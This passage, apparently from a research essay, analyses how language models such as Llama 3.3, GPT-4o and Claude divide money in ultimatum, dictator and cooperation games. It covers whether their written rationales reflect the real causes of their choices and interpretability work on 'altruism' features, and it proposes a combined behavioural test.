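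An accurate fear of refusal can't explain offers this high, because almost nobody refuses an even split. A proposer who offers 92% keeps 8%. Even if the responder is certain to accept that, offering half earns more on average unless its chance of acceptance is below 16%, since 0.16 × 50 = 8. Mistral's $9 offer would earn more than a $5 offer only if the responder's chance of accepting $5 were below 20%.

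Mistral's average offer fell as the sum grew, from about 70% at $10 to about 54% at $10,000. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model were trying only to get something, rather than to maximize its average earnings. Someone with that goal would do well to keep $1 of any sum, so her offer would rise from 90% of $10 to nearly 100% of $10,000.

It is harder to rule out that Llama 3.3 offered 92% because it mistakenly expected most responders to refuse an even split. Its own answers as responder don't support this. As an AI responding to another AI, it required only about 2% of $10. In the same pairing it required about half of $10,000, but even that is far below what it offered.

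The mistaken belief would also have to disappear when the model gives advice. The responder can refuse whether the proposer is Llama 3.3 or its user, yet the offer is 72 points lower when the model advises the user. Llama 3.3 might think that responders are much harsher on AI proposers than on human ones, but it seems simpler to suppose that it gives little weight to money labeled as its own and more to the user's. A model has no use for the money, as the previous section explained, so it loses nothing by offering 92%. If that explanation is right, the danger of refusal is a plausible justification for a large offer rather than the model's reason for making it.

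Araujo and Uhlig didn't include a dictator control, which would help decide the matter. If Llama 3.3 gave about 92% to a recipient who couldn't refuse, fear of refusal wouldn't be needed to explain its ultimatum offer. If it gave 20%, the recipient's power to refuse would explain most of that offer. Einwiller and colleagues' experiment points toward the first possibility, since the earlier Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money as dictator.

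Even so, this wouldn't make Llama 3.3 altruistic in general. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found Llama 3.3 70B among the least cooperative. In the games that measure cooperation, it cooperated 14% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 22% after the other player had defected. A player who cared only about the other's payoff would cooperate almost every time. Llama 3.3's generosity seems specific to prompts that ask it to divide a sum.

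### Written reasons as evidence

Llama 3.3 wrote its reasons before its offer because Araujo and Uhlig's answer template put the rationale before the amounts. The reasons could therefore have influenced the offer. It is equally possible that the prompt had already made the offer likely and the reasons were only a preamble to it.

The content of the rationales gives some reason for doubt. Many models kept using the language of fairness even when their offers moved away from an even split. Some rationales wrongly described the ultimatum game as zero-sum, even though a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Others included advice to play tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although the game had only one round. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a rationale doesn't prove that the offer came from coherent optimization.

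The same warning applies to their view that models rarely copy the experimental literature, because that view rests on what the rationales contain. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of 40% offers could copy that offer and add a sentence about fairness without mentioning the experiments.

In repeated games, models' written reasons match their choices more closely. Affonso told the models that the game would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% in the ninth, but never in the tenth. The Gemini 3 models often wrote about trust and reputation up to the ninth round, then switched to words such as "defect" in the tenth. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a similar change in GPT-4o, which played people sharing a common resource. In the twelfth and last round, it took more, and its stated reasons changed from preserving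 the resource to earning as much as possible in that round.

This agreement between a model's text and its choices shows that the model doesn't write the same kindly text whatever it does, but not that the text causes the choice. The statement that this is the last round could change both independently. Gemini 3 Pro's choices are better evidence of a strategic motive than its vocabulary is, because it stopped cooperating exactly when cooperation could no longer bring any future benefit. Even so, a model trained on accounts of experiments with a known last round could reproduce that drop in cooperation.

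Claude's reasons are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, far more than the 10 to 20% that Affonso gives for people, and it kept writing about fairness and mutual benefit. Affonso suggests that cooperation is a value in itself for Claude, but adds that Claude may simply not be inclined to reason backward from the end. Its cooperation started at 99 to 100%, so the decline to 57% could also be partly strategic.

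The opponents' behavior may also explain that decline. The newest models played against fixed strategies, some of which always defected. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected. If those rates also held in the last round, a cooperation rate of 57% would mean that about 59% of its opponents had just cooperated (0.59 × 93 + 0.41 × 4.5 ≈ 57). Claude may therefore have still been reciprocating in the last round, with no change of plan. A researcher could test this by comparing its cooperation in the ninth and tenth rounds against opponents who had cooperated throughout.

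*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) is more skeptical of written reasons in general. It argues that they tend to justify what a model did rather than reveal what led to it. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments don't test it.

A direct test would change the model's written reasons and keep the prompt the same. Suppose Llama 3.3 writes that the other AI might refuse a small offer and then offers $9 of $10. The researcher replaces that sentence with one that says the other AI will accept anything, and has the model continue from there. If the offer stays at $9, the sentence about refusal had no effect on it. If the offer falls to $1, the sentence does affect the offer, but the researcher would still need to know why the model wrote about refusal.

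### What added reasoning does to giving

The text a model writes when it reasons at length can change its choices a great deal. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a public goods game with three other players. Each player has 100 points and can either keep them or put them into a fund that doubles them and divides them equally among the four. A contributor gets back only 50 points from her own 100, but everyone is better off if all contribute than if none do. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when the prompt made it write 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered contributions by a similar amount.

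The title comes from a study in which people who decided quickly cooperated more than people who took their time. Researchers still dispute that result. The comparison with models is also loose, because a model writing more text isn't like a person resisting an impulse.

The steps GPT-4o wrote for itself weaken the conclusion that reflection makes the model selfish. In a five-step example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", though the game's instructions never mention self-interest. That step gives the model a goal, much as Zhu and colleagues did when they told models to maximize their own payoff. The extra steps may have lowered cooperation by adding this goal rather than by helping the model understand the game.

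Li and Shirado then compared four models with their reasoning counterparts from the same developers, running each model 100 times per game. The table shows each model's average gift in the dictator game and how often it cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Model without and with reasoning | Dictator gift | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% |
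| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% |

All four reasoning models gave less as dictator than their non-reasoning counterparts. The Claude row is the cleanest comparison because it shows the same model with reasoning off and on. Its gift fell by 9 points, but its cooperation barely changed. GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so other training differences may explain part of the much larger drop in that row.

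The lower gifts bring the models closer to people, with R1 and Gemini's thinking model within 2 percentage points of Engel's human average of 28%. A researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that reasoning makes models more human. Reasoning might have this effect by helping models recite human results, since a model that writes at length has more room to recall what people did in experiments, as DeepSeek-R1 did in one of the ultimatum excerpts that Polachek and colleagues published.

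R1's answers as responder also fit this explanation better than selfishness. Li and Shirado asked models for the smallest offer they would accept in the ultimatum game. A selfish responder accepts almost anything, so if reasoning simply made models selfish, it should lower their thresholds. The threshold fell slightly from 10% for GPT-4o to 7% for o1, but it rose from 10% for DeepSeek-V3 to 22% for R1. Claude's also rose when thinking was on.

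These dictator gifts aren't pure residual giving either. The prompt describes everything else, including "future interaction", as uncertain, so a cautious player might give something in case she meets the recipient again. When Polachek and colleagues told the dictator that the lowest offer would earn her the most, DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing in almost every run. It gave 28% under the other prompt, so the instructions made a bigger difference than reasoning did in any of the four pairs.

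Later studies suggest that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives rather than less cooperative in general. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded more strongly to the other player's strategy than models without reasoning. It also included a harmony game, in which cooperating pays a player more whatever the other player does. The reasoning models always cooperated in this game. The other models didn't, so they may not have processed the payoffs correctly. In Affonso's data, thinking had little effect on cooperation in the two model families where the same model could run with or without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it, and the two rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point.

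None of these experiments measured how reasoning affects the gap between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts. In Li and Shirado's ultimatum game, the model plays only the responder. If reasoning helps a model recognize that the recipient can't reject a dictator's gift, its gifts should fall while its ultimatum offers stay about the same, and the gap should widen. If reasoning only gives it a goal of earning more, its ultimatum offers should fall too, to the lowest amount it expects responders to accept. Running both games on a single model, with reasoning switched on and off, would settle this with little effort.

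### Features inside the model

Researchers can also look for causes in a model's internal activity, without relying on what the model writes. In April 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this for giving in the dictator game in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer with a single number, so it wrote no reasons.

The first two prompts differ only in whether they tell the model that it is a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave 49.1% when told it was generous and 22.1% when told it was selfish. With neither word, it gave 46.4%, so its default is close to its generous setting.

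Zhang and colleagues then looked for what differed inside the model. A model's activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, and each number may help represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a list as a sum of "features", which are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. Only a few features are active at a time. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activity under the selfish prompt from the activity under the generous one and measured how far the difference pointed along each feature. They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, which used different amounts of money or synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They discarded features for which the difference changed direction between pairs, and kept the 2,048 strongest of the rest, or 0.024% of all features.

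To test whether these features affect generosity rather than only correlate with it, Zhang and colleagues ran the generous prompt but replaced the features' activity with the values from the selfish prompt. The average gift fell from 49.1% to 30.5%. That drop is about two-thirds of the difference between the two prompts, even though the model was still reading the word "generous".

Zhang and colleagues sorted the features by whether they were more active on quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, or on multi-step problems, such as school mathematics. Overwriting the multi-step features lowered the gift by 10.3 points, while overwriting the quick-judgment features lowered it by 1.0, hardly more than overwriting a random set did. Overwriting both groups together lowered it by 18.8, more than the sum of their separate effects, so they evidently work in combination.

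Some of the features make the model more likely to produce words for dividing or keeping money, such as "split", "half" and "zero", and others promote words for feelings, such as "sad" and "guilt". Overwriting the money features changed the gifts substantially, while overwriting the feeling features had almost no effect. This counts somewhat against the idea that the model gives out of anything like sympathy or guilt. But the features may represent the answer rather than the reason for it, since a feature that promotes "50" will push the gift toward 50 whatever the model's reason for choosing that amount.

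### From dictator gifts to ultimatum offers

To see whether the features matter in other games, Zhang and colleagues combined them into one direction and pushed the model's activity along it, without mentioning generosity or selfishness in the prompt. In the dictator game, pushing toward generosity concentrated the gifts at half, and pushing toward selfishness moved them toward zero. Ultimatum offers moved in the same directions. In the trust game, senders passed on 16.4% of their money without a push, 43.2% with a push toward generosity and 2.8% with a push toward selfishness.

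Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model reuses some of the same internal representations across games. This conclusion is reasonable, and it implies that dictator gifts and ultimatum offers partly share a cause inside the model, which comparisons of averages can't show. It is less clear that the shared cause is altruism.

Pushing the model toward generosity also raised the smallest offer it would accept as responder, which isn't kinder to the proposer. A preference for equal shares would explain both the higher demands and the higher offers. It would also explain why such pushes raise dictator gifts to half but no further.

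The trust game results are also hard to explain by altruism. Without any push, the model gave 46.4% as dictator, when the recipient got a dollar for each dollar given. As sender, it passed on only 16.4%, although each dollar was tripled and some might come back. An altruist should send at least as much as she gives as dictator. A player who wants equal shares has less reason to send that much, because the tripling lets her equalize payoffs with a smaller transfer, but she would still send 25% if she expected nothing back.

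Zhang and colleagues checked whether the push changed every number the model produced, and found that it had a negligible effect on three arithmetic puzzles. They also applied it to choices between money today and money next year, and between a safe and a risky investment. They relate the results to evidence that people's preferences in different areas are correlated. But if the push changes choices that affect nobody else, it can't be acting only through concern for a recipient.

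Fan and colleagues did similar work on Llama 3.3 70B, the model that offered 92% to another AI, but studied it only as responder. The most active features during the ultimatum game had labels such as "economic tradeoffs and payoff structures in social contexts" and "game theory concepts involving cooperation versus competition". A feature for descriptions of experimental procedures and participants' tasks was also active, but ranked lower. So the model appears to detect that the prompt resembles an experiment, which a reciter would need to do. But an active feature may not influence the choice, and Fan and colleagues didn't switch this one off to test whether it did.

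Fan and colleagues also searched for a direction for altruism, counting every accepted offer as high altruism and every refusal as low. By that standard, the textbook selfish responder, who accepts $1 out of $100, is as altruistic as possible. Fan and colleagues' altruistic push makes the model accept smaller offers, whereas Zhang and colleagues' generous push makes it demand more, so the two studies disagree about which change in a responder's behavior is kind.

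Neither experiment isolates the effect of the veto. Measuring how the selfish push changes the offer gap could do so. If a model offers money partly to avoid refusal, the push should reduce its dictator gift to almost nothing but leave its ultimatum offer near the lowest share it expects responders to accept. If both fall to the same level, the model wasn't taking refusal into account. Zhang and colleagues ran both games with the push but report the ultimatum results only as shifts in the distribution of offers.

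Another way would be to repeat their first step with a different pair of prompts, identical except that the responder can refuse in only one. The researcher would find the features that differ, then overwrite them during the ultimatum game with their values from the dictator game. If the offer fell to the amount the model gives in the dictator game, that would suggest that the responder's power to refuse affects the offer through those features. This would be much stronger evidence than a sentence in which the model mentions refusal.

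### A combined test

A behavioral test can separate the main explanations without access to a model's internal activity. The prompt has to state how the other player will respond, so that mistaken beliefs about the response can't affect the result. The test has to vary separately whether the other player can reject the offer and whether the players will interact again, and it has to be run in two wordings, the familiar one with dollars and an unfamiliar one that no published experiment has used.

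To make the wording unfamiliar, the prompt could say that the model shares a machine with another agent and is filling in the booking sheet for the next 100 hours. In the version with a veto, the other agent can cancel the sheet, leaving both with no hours. In the version with a future, the other agent fills in the following sheet by a fixed rule, booking 50 hours for the model if the model gave it at least 30, and none otherwise. The prompt gives the model no goal or character, and the model has to state both shares so that a misreading of the question is visible.

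The table shows how many hours, or dollars out of 100, four kinds of player would hand over. The selfish strategist wants as much as possible for herself. The altruist maximizes the sum of the square roots of the two payoffs, as in the previous section. The norm follower wants equal payoffs but would rather have a smaller share than nothing. The reciter knows the average human offer when the recipient has a veto and the average gift when the recipient doesn't, and ignores everything else.

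| Version | Selfish strategist | Altruist | Norm follower | Reciter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto, no future | 0 | 50 | 50 | 28 |
| Veto, other accepts 20 or more | 20 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Veto, other accepts only 60 or more | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| No veto, future as described | 30 | 50 | 50 | 28 |
| No veto, no future, each unit given becomes four | 0 | 80 | 20 | 28 |
| Change from familiar to unfamiliar wording | None | None | None | Unpredictable |

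All four players behave differently from one another only in the version where each unit given becomes four. That version has no veto and no future rounds, so it can't show how a model responds to either. The altruist and the norm follower behave identically until the price of giving changes, when one gives more and the other gives less. The selfish strategist gives the other player exactly what the stated rule requires. The reciter stands out when the responder accepts only 60 or more, because it offers 40, is rejected and earns nothing.

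The prompt can also state the chance that the other agent accepts an offer. If the other agent accepts 20 hours 90% of the time and always accepts 50, the selfish strategist still offers 20, since this earns her 0.9 × 80 = 72 hours on average, more than the 50 she would get from an even split. If the other agent accepts 20 only half the time, she offers 50, because offering 20 would now earn her only 40 on average. A model that changes its offers in this way is using the stated chance, not just reacting to the word "refuse".

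In separate runs, the researcher should leave out the rule and ask the model how likely the other player is to accept various offers, since the question itself may draw attention to refusal. This would settle why Llama 3.3 offered 92%, which its explanations leave open. If it answers that an even split will probably be refused, and offers much less once the prompt states that any offer of 10 or more will succeed, its 92% came from a mistaken belief. If it still offers 92% with the rule in the prompt, the risk of refusal doesn't explain the offer, regardless of the explanations it gave.

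Averages could be misleading here, as they are with people. A model that gives nothing in half its runs and splits evenly in the rest would average 25, close to the reciter's 28. The researcher therefore has to report how often each answer occurs and repeat the test with several wordings of each version.

Some models will fit none of the columns. For example, Llama 3.3's offers to other AIs are closer to those of a player who puts no value on its own share and gives away all 100 units in every row.
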